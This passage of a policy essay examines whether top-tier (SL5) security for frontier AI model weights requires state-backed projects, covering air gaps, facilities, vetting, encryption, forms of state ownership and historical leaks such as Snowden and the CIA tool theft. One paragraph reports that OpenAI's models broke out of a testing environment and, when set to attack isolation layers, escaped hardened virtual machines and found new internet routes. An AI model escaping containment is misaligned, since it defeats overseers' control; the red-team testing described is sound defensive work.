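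A government laboratory would have the same couriers and the same wait, so this part of the standard gives it no technical advantage. A state could make it easier to fit the whole training run on one site. Thiergart suggested in her 2025 talk that governments might reward secure developers with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. These are ordinary industrial policies, and private developers could benefit from them as much as a public laboratory could.

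Recent events provide some evidence that frontier training can work without the internet. In October 2026, about three months after OpenAI's systems broke out of a testing environment, the company announced that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (2026) describes an offline environment behind several layers of isolation. When OpenAI used its strongest models to attack those layers, the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

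OpenAI's published measures restrict outside connections but don't remove them, so they don't amount to an air gap. SecurityWeek reported in August that the company had rearranged its network boundaries so that one compromised task could not by itself open a way to the internet or to internal networks. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described containing research models in "sandboxed environments", or restricted computing spaces. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, monitoring software automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and a separate mechanism can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model could reach the internet only if the network had an outside connection.

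The two arrangements also have different purposes. OpenAI mainly wanted to stop its models from getting out, and the announcement concerned the models' internet access. An air gap also has to keep out spies, so under the draft standard researchers' computers on the protected network would lose their internet connection too. A 35-second halt is useful against a model that misbehaves visibly, but much less useful against an intruder who has been copying files unnoticed for months. OpenAI has shown that a private company with a strong reason can cut frontier models off from the internet within months, but not that its researchers could work under SL5.

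### Buildings, chips and components

A company can copy most of the physical protection of a SCIF, a US facility built and accredited for the most sensitive intelligence. The main American rules for building one are public, and the draft adapts some of them. The sealed rooms also need soundproofing. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 if it is in approved containers. Racks that process the weights need enclosures that reduce the power of radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The draft is stricter than the SCIF rules in one respect, because it requires enclave traffic leaving the secure zone to run through hardened, alarmed conduit even when the developer has already encrypted it.

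Few commercial builders have experience of this work. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) found that current data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient control of emissions outside classified settings. Developers would have to hire people who learned to do this on government projects. Thiergart's team is already prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme.

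The government's advantage here is what it knows about attacks. The draft relies on an emissions standard from 1992. A company can meet that standard, but it can't find out what the NSA has learned since then about reading a computer's signals from a distance.

The draft also calls for each AI chip to keep its own keys, prove its identity to other chips, encrypt everything it sends and refuse access to its host computer. Nobody needs a state's permission to design such a chip, and Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, already removes the need to trust the host's processor. A developer would have a harder time persuading manufacturers to make these chips. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that so few companies sell key AI hardware that buyers have little bargaining power. A government could help with money or large orders. It also has anti-tamper technology that it has so far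 considered too sensitive to share, and Nevo's plan for IFP would have agencies license or release some of it.

For components, the draft calls for companies to keep lists of approved suppliers, pass security requirements down to subcontractors, X-ray parts and test for counterfeits. A private buyer can do all of this. But companies can use the Trusted Foundry programme, through which the US government gets chips from vetted factories, only if they are working on a government contract. Thiergart and colleagues think the programme could be useful for some components, but they don't require it.

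Governments can't fix some of the remaining weaknesses in the supply chain either. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to bring the supply chain onshore, and a state-run project would have to buy from much the same factories. Nobody has invented a reliable detector for malicious training data, so a government laboratory would lack one too.

### What an employer can find out about its staff

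Personnel security supports the third premise better than the other four streams do. The draft sets out five internal clearances, called sensitivity levels, which run from ordinary corporate access to custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances. For the top two levels, investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

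Employees also accept more restrictions at higher levels. From the third level, they must report foreign contacts and limit outside work. From the fourth, they also give notice of travel. Custodians of the weights accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest the private sector can feasibly come to a government clearance.

A company vetting its staff mainly lacks information. It can ask about foreign contacts and call references, but it can check the answers only against sources open to private employers, so a trained agent with a well-prepared history might pass. Government investigators can consult records that agencies don't share with employers, including intelligence on foreign recruiters.

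Employment law limits private checks further. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer commissions a background report from an outside firm. As Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, obtain written authorisation and offer the candidate a copy of the report. These protections are reasonable for ordinary job applicants, but a foreign agent could use them to learn what the investigators had found. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works to counter economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the act can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all.

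Monitoring employees after they join also raises legal questions. Thiergart and colleagues say it is unresolved whether their plans are feasible under California's privacy laws or Illinois's law on biometric data.

To compensate for weak vetting, the draft requires two people to approve sensitive operations on the weights. Suppose two of a company's 100 custodians secretly work for a foreign state. If the company forms pairs at random, the chance that a given pair consists of those two is 1 in 4,950. The protection is much weaker if the spies can arrange their own shifts, and it doesn't stop a single employee from disclosing what they remember.

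Many of the people to be vetted are from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, as of July 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied overseas, so the share without citizenship must be lower. Companies don't publish their own figures. Thiergart said the proportion of non-citizens among technical staff was extremely high and thought some of them might be irreplaceable. The only figure she gave was informal and concerned the regional origin of one company's staff, not their citizenship.

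Ordinary security clearances would not solve this, because with rare exceptions only US citizens can hold one. Thiergart also said the clearance process is too slow for the AI industry, though she didn't say how long it takes. Private vetting can include non-citizens, but it is weakest when a candidate's schools, former employers and relatives are in another country. If that country's government is trying to steal the weights, its records may be worthless. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet worked out how to screen non-citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

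Export law adds a separate obstacle. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. Just Security notes that companies in other industries have complied for decades by using written plans for who may see what. However, some employees need individual licences and must stay away from the controlled work while their applications are pending. The US government's policy is to refuse Chinese nationals licences for technical data under its arms export rules. An employer could find a Chinese researcher completely trustworthy and still have to exclude them from certain weapons-related tests.

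The government can also widen these restrictions with little warning. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, including foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone outside the company and for its own foreign staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, but a developer could lose much of its research team if a rule like that took effect in the middle of a training run.

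Federal help with vetting may become easier to get. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued a week before the letter to Anthropic, told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, and listed help with personnel vetting as a possible form of support. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the company only a recommendation about access, which would make the candidate's right to see an employer's report less of a problem. Congress could also exempt a narrow set of AI jobs from the state procedures that cause the difficulty.

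There are precedents for vetting private employees without bringing them into government. Nevo's plan for IFP cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees privately run power plants, as a precedent for exemptions from employment law. The federal fact sheet *Personnel Vetting Basics* also includes a category of vetting for people who could materially affect national security "with or without access to classified information", so the weights would not necessarily have to become classified. That category covers the government's own workforce, including contractors, so extending it to an ordinary AI company might require a contract or a new law.

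The SL5 Task Force revised its standard in June 2026 to set out both possibilities. *Personnel Screening* describes a formal government partnership, which would provide the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority, and the private system of sensitivity levels, which companies could run alone. The task force still calls vetting at the highest levels an active area of research, so it is not yet clear whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5.

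The number of people who need government-grade vetting may be manageable. Just Security proposes simple identity and list checks for most employees, a closer look at foreign contacts for those who use unreleased models, and the most rigorous scrutiny for the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. If 50 of a developer's several thousand employees were in the last group, the government would need to investigate only those 50. Protecting research secrets to the same standard would require many more investigations, since far more employees know them.

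Government vetting can also fail. The intelligence agencies on RAND's list of severe breaches had access to all these powers. A state can catch some agents whom a private employer would miss, but nobody has published an estimate of how many. Without one, it is hard to say whether private vetting falls short of SL5 or is just less effective than government vetting.

### Accreditation and encryption

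Under the draft, a company's chief security officer or site security manager decides whether a secure building meets the standard, whereas a government official makes that decision for a real SCIF. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private certification provides meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because a security chief who fails a building may hold up a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to prepare.

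A training approval regime would largely fix this, because the approving body would have to inspect the site before accepting the company's claims. It could borrow staff and methods from the agencies that accredit SCIFs. The state would then take part in every SL5 approval, but it would inspect the sites without owning them, much as it does with aircraft factories.

Encryption is a smaller issue than it may seem. It matters most for the long-distance links between a developer's sites. The draft calls for two encryptors in a row from different suppliers, each with a module validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard that commercial products can meet. Government bodies and their contractors can also use Type 1 encryptors, which the NSA certifies to a higher standard. Thiergart and colleagues say Type 1 encryptors may be preferable and have not settled whether commercial ones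 are sufficient.

Using two suppliers narrows the gap. If an attacker had a 10 per cent chance of breaking each device, and the chances were independent, it would have a 1 per cent chance of breaking both. In practice the devices may share a component or a design mistake, which would raise that figure. Still, the draft's idea comes from the NSA's programme for protecting classified data with layers of commercial products, so the NSA evidently trusts the approach for some secrets. A developer could avoid long-distance links by putting its staff and computers in one place, although it might struggle to persuade its engineers to move there.

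### Counterintelligence and testing

A company's security team can see attacks on its own systems, but it can't intercept a foreign agency's communications or recruit a source inside the agency, and trying would be illegal. Only states run this kind of counterintelligence, which can reveal an operation before it reaches the developer. *AI Security Priorities* argues that nation-state threats exceed what any single company can handle, and recommends that governments share classified threat intelligence with developers.

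The government could do this without taking over the developer. Under Nevo's plan, intelligence agencies would collect information specifically on threats to AI, issue regular and emergency warnings, and speed up security clearances for key people in the industry. Only those who received the warnings would need clearances. The rest of the security team could act on instructions such as "replace this device" without knowing how the problem was discovered.

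Governments can also reduce the number of attacks through deterrence, by convincing other states that the consequences of stealing or sabotaging AI systems would outweigh the benefits. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a national deterrence strategy as the most important item on their list, ahead of every technical measure. For the illustrative site that stops four in five top-priority operations, cutting the number of attempts from five to two would alone raise the chance of keeping the weights secure from about one in three to 64 per cent. A private developer would benefit as much as a government laboratory, provided the government was willing to retaliate on its behalf.

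Testing is harder without state help, at least if the rule requires a level of security rather than a checklist of measures. Developers can hire commercial teams to attack their systems, and OpenAI's use of its own models shows that AI can make such tests more thorough. But OC5 attackers have expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and a tester who lacks it can't show that a defence would withstand it. Nevo argues that commercial testers can't replicate the most advanced state techniques. He wants quarterly test attacks led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins, deception of staff and the credentials of a supposed rogue employee.

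The United States already runs milder versions of such tests. CISA protects civilian networks and critical infrastructure, and its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes an exercise in which it attacked an infrastructure organisation at that organisation's request. In early 2023, CISA also ran a long simulation of a state operation against a federal civilian agency, without notice. These exercises show that government attackers can test outside organisations without taking charge of them, but not that the NSA would expose its best tools in such a test. If the NSA used an undisclosed flaw, the developer could repair it and perhaps report it, and the NSA could then no longer rely on it against foreign targets. The NSA might well hold back, and the developer would then pass a test that was weaker than a real attack.

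### Private companies already do secret work

Private companies have long managed work that relies on state security powers. Cloud companies run data centres for secret US government data under IL6, which the *SL5 Control Catalog* uses as its starting point. Defence contractors build missiles and submarines, and a contractor operates the Texas plant where the United States assembles its nuclear warheads. If SL5 needs government vetting, accredited buildings and Type 1 encryption, private companies have an established way to get all three.

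This counts strongly against the idea that only government laboratories could meet the requirements. It is weaker evidence that a company could meet them alone, because all these companies work under government sponsorship. A company can't simply apply for the clearance that lets it hold classified material. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company for particular work that requires access. Holding secret data also doesn't show that a company has reached SL5. IL6 covers information classified as secret, which is below top secret. The task force doesn't think IL6 is enough, so it is adding further measures.

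A defence contractor's arrangements might also be a poor fit for an AI developer. A clearance covers work that the government has classified, while a developer trains one model for research, for sale and perhaps for several governments. If the government put the model itself under a classified contract, the developer would get stronger vetting but would generally have to take non-citizens off the work. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest information-sharing arrangements or new legal authority, either of which might let a developer use government investigations while keeping its foreign staff.

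A private developer could get state help and remain private, but it couldn't force a government to provide that help. An agency short of investigators might vet one company's staff first and leave another's waiting for a year. If training approval depended on that vetting, the agency would in effect decide who could train, even if the approving body treated every applicant alike.

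## What counts as a state-backed project

The broad definition of a state-backed project covers both a company where a government agency vets 50 employees and a company that an agency owns. The agency has far less say over the company's AI in the first case. If frontier training were confined to state-backed projects, the degree of state control over AI would therefore depend on the form of backing.

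State backing can take at least five forms:

| Form of backing | Who owns the weights | Who decides what to train | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and threat intelligence | The company | The company | The company pays for its defences, the state for its intelligence work |
| Sponsored clearances and testing | The company | The company, though an agency can keep particular people off the work | Mostly the company; the state pays its investigators and test attackers |
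| Government-owned facility that companies use or run | Depends on the contract | The company, or the agency that allocates the space | The state pays for the site and may charge its users |
| Government direction of private developers | The company, on paper | The state, by order or veto | The company, unless the state pays for what it orders |
| Full public ownership | The state | The state | Taxpayers |

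State involvement generally increases down the table, but a government can do what one row describes without doing what the rows above it describe. When the Commerce Department restricted access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it directed a private developer without helping it with security. A government could also own a data centre and take no interest in what its tenants train.

If accepting government advice were enough to make a project state-backed, the confinement claim would mean little, because hardly any American company now training frontier models would be excluded. According to *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 analysis in The Cairo Review, leading American developers already cooperate with the government's AI testing centre, and Anthropic has engineers working inside the NSA.

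### Help that leaves the developer private

Vetting and testing give a government more influence than advice does, but the company can still own the weights and choose what to train. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to improve security at AI developers, all of which leave the developers privately owned. It draws on interviews and seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care.

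In the strictest approach Mitch and colleagues describe, Congress would create an institute inside the Commerce Department with power over high-risk developers. Those developers would register their models, submit security plans and accept inspections and test attacks by government specialists. The institute could suspend a developer that failed to comply. Mitch and colleagues rate this approach highest for security and think it is the most likely to produce defences that work against states. They also expect it to cost the industry the most.

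Their loosest approach relies on voluntary cooperation. The government offers companies intelligence, test attacks and access to its vetting programmes. They rate its security as low because some companies would use the help and others wouldn't. Both approaches include government test attacks, so much of the difference comes from whether the law compels companies to act. The ratings are judgements about hypothetical schemes. None of the four schemes involves public ownership, so the ratings can't show whether a state project would do better.

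### Nevo's plan and the national laboratories

Nevo's plan for IFP would give the government a much larger role. The government would own the full-scale SL5 facilities and operate them through partnerships with private organisations, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Pentagon or the Energy Department would lead construction, the Pentagon would handle physical security, and intelligence agencies would handle counterintelligence. Only vetted people needed to run the site could enter.

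The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one of them. The government owns the buildings and equipment, sets the laboratory's mission and pays its costs. The contractor can be a university, a company, a non-profit body or a partnership between them. The contractor manages the laboratory for a fee and employs the staff, so most of the scientists are not civil servants. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the contractor is a partnership between the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a non-profit research organisation. If the department gives the contract to someone else, the laboratory stays where it is and most of the staff keep working there for the new contractor.

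Outside companies can use the laboratories too. For instance, they can apply for time on Oak Ridge's supercomputers, which is generally free for users who intend to publish their results. Companies that want to keep their results secret pay the full cost.

An AI developer could therefore work at a government site as a contractor or as a customer. A contractor would train models that the government had ordered and paid for, and the government would probably demand ownership of the weights or broad rights to use them. A customer could choose which model to train, pay for the computing and keep the weights. Nevo does not say which arrangement the plan would use or who would own the weights. Laboratory contractors can often keep the patents on their inventions while the government receives a free licence to use them. A similar deal for AI would let the developer sell access to a model while the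 government ran its own copy.

A customer's freedom would depend on how much space was available. Suppose the only SL5 site had room for two frontier training runs a year and five developers wanted to use it. Whoever allocated the space would choose which two could train, even if the contracts left every technical decision to the developers. The government could limit its discretion by auctioning the space or publishing its criteria, but it would still decide how many runs took place.

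Nevo's argument for public ownership is mostly practical. The plan describes a highly secure AI data centre as "unlikely to happen without US government support", but the government could provide money or expertise without owning the site. The proposed feasibility study would consider whether builders could upgrade existing commercial sites. Companies could also use the resulting security tools directly. The plan therefore gives a reason for the government to build the first site, but it doesn't show that a privately owned site couldn't reach SL5.

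### Soft nationalization

A government may be able to control AI without owning the companies that develop it. This is the central idea of "soft nationalization", a thesis from 2024. Its proponents expect the US government to increase its control over frontier developers gradually as its security concerns grow. It could begin with inspections and reporting requirements, then place officials inside the companies, control who works there or take seats on their boards. Full nationalization, in which the state takes over both ownership and control, would be a last resort.

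Proponents give several reasons to think that government takeovers will be rare. American policymakers tend to credit competition for their country's lead in AI and would worry about losing that lead. Some frontier developers are parts of companies worth more than $1 trillion, whose other products depend on their models, so a takeover would disrupt the parent company's business and meet fierce legal and political resistance. Some combination of milder measures would probably give the government most of what it wants without this trouble.

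Critics reply that these obstacles look large only while the government sees AI as an ordinary industry. A president who believed a company was months away from an AI that could overpower any army would probably find the money for compensation and leave the legal disputes for later. Proponents answer that even a frightened government would mainly want control over specific things such as hacking tools and foreign access, and that officials would try the milder measures in the years before they became that alarmed. This forecast is reasonable if concern rises gradually, but much less reliable if the alarm comes suddenly.

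Needing government approval for large training runs does not in itself make a developer state-backed. A drug company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration to sell a new medicine, and few people would call it state-backed for that reason. Proponents count approval of training runs among the tools of soft nationalization, and by that standard any approval rule, even one that required only SL2, would bring every frontier developer under a degree of state control. But the confinement claim is about developers that need a government's help to qualify for approval.

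### Whether Washington or Beijing would take over

The Cairo Review also expects Washington to move in stages. The government would first demand information about models and training runs, then require its permission for some training and releases, and then bring developers into classified work at secure facilities. The most likely result resembles the defence industry, with private owners, staff with security clearances, and a government that gets priority in a crisis.

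Events since June 2026 fit the early part of that forecast. An executive order that month rejected compulsory licensing and instead invited developers to give the government 30 days' access to new models before release. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was describing a de facto licensing system for models. The administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

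The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push the US government towards a takeover: a model with recognised dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A developer's failure to reach SL5 is not on the list. China's theft of a leading model might count as a geopolitical shock, but the government would then be reacting to the theft rather than to the developer's security level.

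American policymakers no longer avoid ownership. The federal government now holds shares in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). Klaassen sees the purchases as attempts to gain control, unlike past rescues. *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (Press, 2026) finds that the Pentagon never stated a legal basis for its holdings and that the likely justifications don't work. Legal doubts evidently haven't stopped this administration from becoming a shareholder, although buying shares in a supplier is far easier than taking over Google's AI research.

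The government may take stakes in AI developers next. In June, President Trump spoke of making the public partners in the AI boom (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). He later told TIME that he would not nationalize the frontier developers but "might" take stakes in them (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). According to the same article, OpenAI had reportedly offered the government a 5 per cent stake in July. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

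At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5 per cent stake would be worth about $43 billion, which is in the same range as Nevo's estimate of the cost of building SL5 facilities. But if OpenAI gave the shares away, it would raise no money for security, and a 5 per cent shareholder can't normally decide what a company trains. The stake therefore wouldn't make OpenAI any more state-backed in the sense that matters for SL5.

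A larger stake could bring real control, but its advocates want it for reasons unrelated to weight theft. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would claim half of every "systemically important" AI company, including chip makers, and distribute annual payments to Americans. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that the companies should be fully nationalized because oligarchs should not control a technology that threatens people's jobs, freedom and lives.

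In China, formal ownership is an even weaker guide to who is in charge. The Cairo Review calls the Chinese approach "state steering". Beijing can influence private developers through licences, purchasing, Communist Party channels and the allocation of computing power, so it has less need to seize them. A takeover could also drive away the researchers who make the companies valuable. Beijing might take tougher measures if an indispensable developer resisted its guidance, if a model caused a serious safety or political incident, or if a crisis broke out over Taiwan. Even then, it would probably start with stricter licensing or state-owned partners.

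An international approving body that classified projects by their registered owners would record many Chinese developers as private, even though officials could redirect them with a phone call. To avoid this, it would have to look at who can give a developer orders and who supplies its computing power.

### Three hard cases

A more useful test of state backing is whether a project would lose its training approval if the government withdrew its help. A looser test would make every company state-backed, because all companies benefit from roads, courts and an army.

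A private AI developer whose employees hold government clearances would be state-backed under the test only if the approving body insisted on government vetting. If the body also accepted private vetting, the developer could lose its clearances and continue training. Defence contractors and some nuclear companies already employ cleared staff. Companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission need facility security clearances if they handle classified information, and the Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would align their rules with those for other industrial contractors.

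A private tenant in a state data centre depends on the government if it has nowhere else to go. It could move if other SL5 sites were privately owned. But if the government owned the only SL5 site, it could stop the tenant's research by closing the building, and the tenant could do little with the weights it legally owned until the site reopened. A company could therefore go from state-backed to independent when a private SL5 site became available, even if its shareholders and models stayed the same.

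A multinational public project would be state-backed by any definition, but no single state would control it. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a possible model. Its member states contribute according to their national income, and each has one vote on its governing council. In a similar AI project, member states might jointly own the weights and let the council decide what to train.

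Vetting staff would be harder at a multinational project than at a national one, because some member states might be among those most capable of stealing the weights. A government that screened its own nationals could clear its own spies. The members would have to screen one another's candidates, which would require sharing sensitive records, or create a joint vetting service that none of them controlled, and no existing clearance system was built to do either.

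### Nuclear plants and enemy states

American nuclear law treats hostile states in almost the opposite way to an SL5 rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967; 10 CFR 50.13) exempts applicants for reactor licences from taking measures specifically against attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The government adopted the rule amid fears that Cuba might attack nuclear plants in Florida, to make clear that private owners were not responsible for stopping attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out.

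Plant owners must still defend against a "design basis threat", which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) defines as the largest adversary that a private security force can reasonably be expected to defeat. This threat includes several groups attacking at once, attackers willing to die, help from insiders, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The definition depends on the attackers' abilities, not their nationality, so a plant might have to stop a small team of foreign agents. People in the industry with clearances and a need to know can find further details in classified documents.

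Some members of the public wanted federal guards to protect the plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that it had no authority to provide them and that Congress had not chosen to. It also argued that adding federal guards would split the workforce into two groups, both responsible for reactor safety in an attack, and confuse the chain of command. It preferred that private guards respond first and the authorities send whatever help was necessary. An AI company guarded by soldiers but staffed by its own engineers might have similar problems.

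An SL5 rule would require developers to stop even the most capable attackers, whereas the nuclear rules require only what a private defender can do and leave the rest to the state. A regulator that copied the nuclear rules for AI might require SL3 or SL4 from developers and make government agencies responsible for countering top-priority foreign operations. Private training could then continue, because approval would not depend on reaching SL5. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat frontier developers' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. If so, it would be odd to leave the companies to provide all of that security themselves.

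But this division of labour suits reactors better than weights. The armed forces can see a military attack on a reactor and respond while it is happening, whereas a spy may copy weights unnoticed, and no later response can retrieve them. Private fuel plants with weapons-usable material are a closer comparison, since thieves might want the material. Their owners must defend against theft as well as sabotage but, as with reactors, only as far as a private force reasonably can. American regulators have thus accepted some risk that a stronger attacker could steal even the ingredients of a nuclear bomb.

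Security is private if it would keep its approval without government help. A nuclear plant's security is private by this test, because the owner meets the legal requirement with its own guards and relies on the military only for threats beyond that requirement. The government helps in other ways, for example by limiting the owner's liability for accidents, but this doesn't affect whether the guards can do their job.

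### How much state backing SL5 requires

A company could in principle complete the draft standard's checklist alone, so an SL5 rule would probably require state backing only if it demanded evidence that a site would stop most OC5 operations. The best-supported version of the confinement claim is therefore that a rule demanding this evidence would confine frontier training to developers whose governments agreed to vet key staff and test their defences. Those developers could still own the weights, choose what to train and pay most of the cost.

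A government-owned facility would be necessary only if private developers could not or would not build a suitable one. The largest companies could probably raise the money, so this depends more on whether they can get the technology and permits in time. The government would direct a project only if officials wanted a say in what the models are for. It would take full ownership only if they believed that private owners were unacceptable or that the state would guard the weights better. The evidence on SL5, the top security tier, does not show that any of these conditions holds.

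A government could still use vetting and testing to gain the control that SL5 itself does not require. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon reportedly objected to those limits. The Cairo Review describes the dispute as a fight over who sets the boundaries for military AI. Under an outcome-based SL5 rule, Anthropic might need the Pentagon's vetting before it could train its next model, and the Pentagon could offer to speed up that vetting if Anthropic dropped the limits. Congress could make that harder by requiring agencies to decide vetting requests by a fixed deadline, on security grounds alone, and by giving developers a right of appeal.

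## Whether state projects would meet the requirement and be safer

The confinement claim assumes that governments could reach SL5 where companies have not. The latest assessments of companies match the earlier estimates. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a December 2026 Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic had conceded in its August risk report that no frontier developer was secure against state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws.

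Nobody has published a similar rating for a government laboratory. The best available evidence is how well governments have kept other secrets, and most of it comes from the United States.

### Secrets small enough to carry

In 1941, Britain secretly decided to start research on an atomic bomb, and an informant in its civil service told the Soviet Union within days, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*. At least four Soviet spies later worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the American Manhattan Project designed the bomb. Gibson (2025), in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*, names them as the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, the Army machinist David Greenglass and the Army technician Oscar Seborer. They passed on what they learned in their jobs, partly through a courier. On 29 August 1949, the Soviet Union tested a bomb similar to the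 one the United States had dropped on Nagasaki.

The Manhattan Project is strong evidence that a state can lose its ideas to a determined rival, but weaker evidence about model weights. A bomb design is most like a developer's research secrets, such as its training methods, because a physicist can memorise it, which nobody could do with several terabytes of weights. The Soviets also had to build reactors and produce plutonium before they could use the design, whereas a thief with model weights needs only enough chips to run them.

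Edward Snowden took more than 1.5 million documents as computer files, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016). He began mass downloads on 12 July 2012, while maintaining NSA computers in Hawaii as a contractor. He used two ordinary download tools already on the classified network, searched colleagues' drives with his administrator's privileges, and persuaded several colleagues to give him their login credentials. His job involved moving large numbers of files between servers, so the copying set off no alert.

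Engineers at an AI developer also move huge files. During training, they regularly save complete copies of the weights in case something crashes, so software that looks for unusual traffic could miss a thief copying the weights. The hardware limit in the draft SL5 standard avoids this problem because it caps all outgoing data, suspicious or not.

The Snowden case also weakens the argument that governments are better at vetting. A government contractor completed a new background check on him in May 2011 and found nothing against him. The investigators found no character references beyond his mother and his girlfriend, and they never spoke to his former supervisors at the CIA, one of whom had recorded six counselling sessions in seven months about his behaviour. Because they were working for the government, they could have got information from the CIA more easily than a private employer.

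In 2014, hackers whom US officials linked to China used a contractor's login details to enter the network of the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency. They copied background investigation records on 21.5 million people before the agency discovered the breach in April 2015. The records included completed copies of the SF-86, the questionnaire on which the draft SL5 standard models its own. A foreign agency can use these forms to find cleared employees who have debts or relatives abroad, and choose whom to approach. Government vetting of AI researchers would add their details to files like these.

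The breach is a poor guide to how easily someone could steal weights. Half of a personnel database is still valuable, but a thief who wants a model has to keep copying until the file is nearly complete, because a partial copy is of little use. This gives the defenders more time to notice.

### Losses measured in terabytes

The nearest precedent for the theft of a weight file is the CIA's loss of its hacking tools. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates that an employee took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes from a software development network in spring 2016. For Dean's 8-terabyte model, that range would run from about 2 per cent of the model to more than four complete copies. The range is so wide because the network did not monitor its users' activity. The CIA learned of the theft a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. The investigators admitted that if a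 hostile state had taken the data and kept quiet, the agency might still not know.

The investigators concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never received one folder, which held the finished versions of the tools and took up several terabytes. WikiLeaks had published older versions, even though the ones in the folder were newer and easier to use. The folder was also better protected, and its size made it harder to export. This is some evidence that a large file is safer than a small one, but the extra protection may have mattered more than the size.

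How much a model's size protects it depends on how a thief takes it out. Sending the whole 8-terabyte model through the illustrative limit of 100 kilobytes a second from earlier would take two and a half years. A fast pocket-sized drive can copy a gigabyte a second, so a thief could copy the model onto one in about two and a quarter hours. The CIA network had no effective controls on removable drives.

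Harold Martin took data home for about two decades. According to *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, he worked for at least seven contractors and held clearances up to the highest levels. In August 2016, investigators seized computers, external drives and USB sticks from him. A court filing by the U.S. government, *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016), puts their contents at 50 terabytes or more, enough for six copies of the 8-terabyte model. But prosecutors had not yet determined how much of this was classified, and he had collected it over many years. The case shows that cleared staff can take material home for a very long time without being caught, but not that anyone carried out a single secret file as large as the model.

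A few weeks before the search, a group called the Shadow Brokers began advertising stolen NSA hacking tools online. Nobody has publicly established how the tools got out, and prosecutors never linked Martin to the group. According to NTD, the United States believes that North Korea and Russia used stolen tools in global cyberattacks. One of these attacks, WannaCry, infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. Hacking tools are small enough to copy in one short transfer, so stealing them was probably much easier than stealing weights would be. As with weights, though, the owner could not get the copies back.

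### Why the record is hard to read

Few of these thieves had to overcome anything like SL5. Users of the CIA's network shared administrator passwords. In 2016, the House Intelligence Committee reported that the CIA had still not introduced multi-factor authentication, such as a physical token alongside a password, for users of its main systems. RAND's benchmark includes multi-factor authentication at SL1, its lowest level. Four of the improvements the NSA had planned after Snowden remained unfinished more than three years later.

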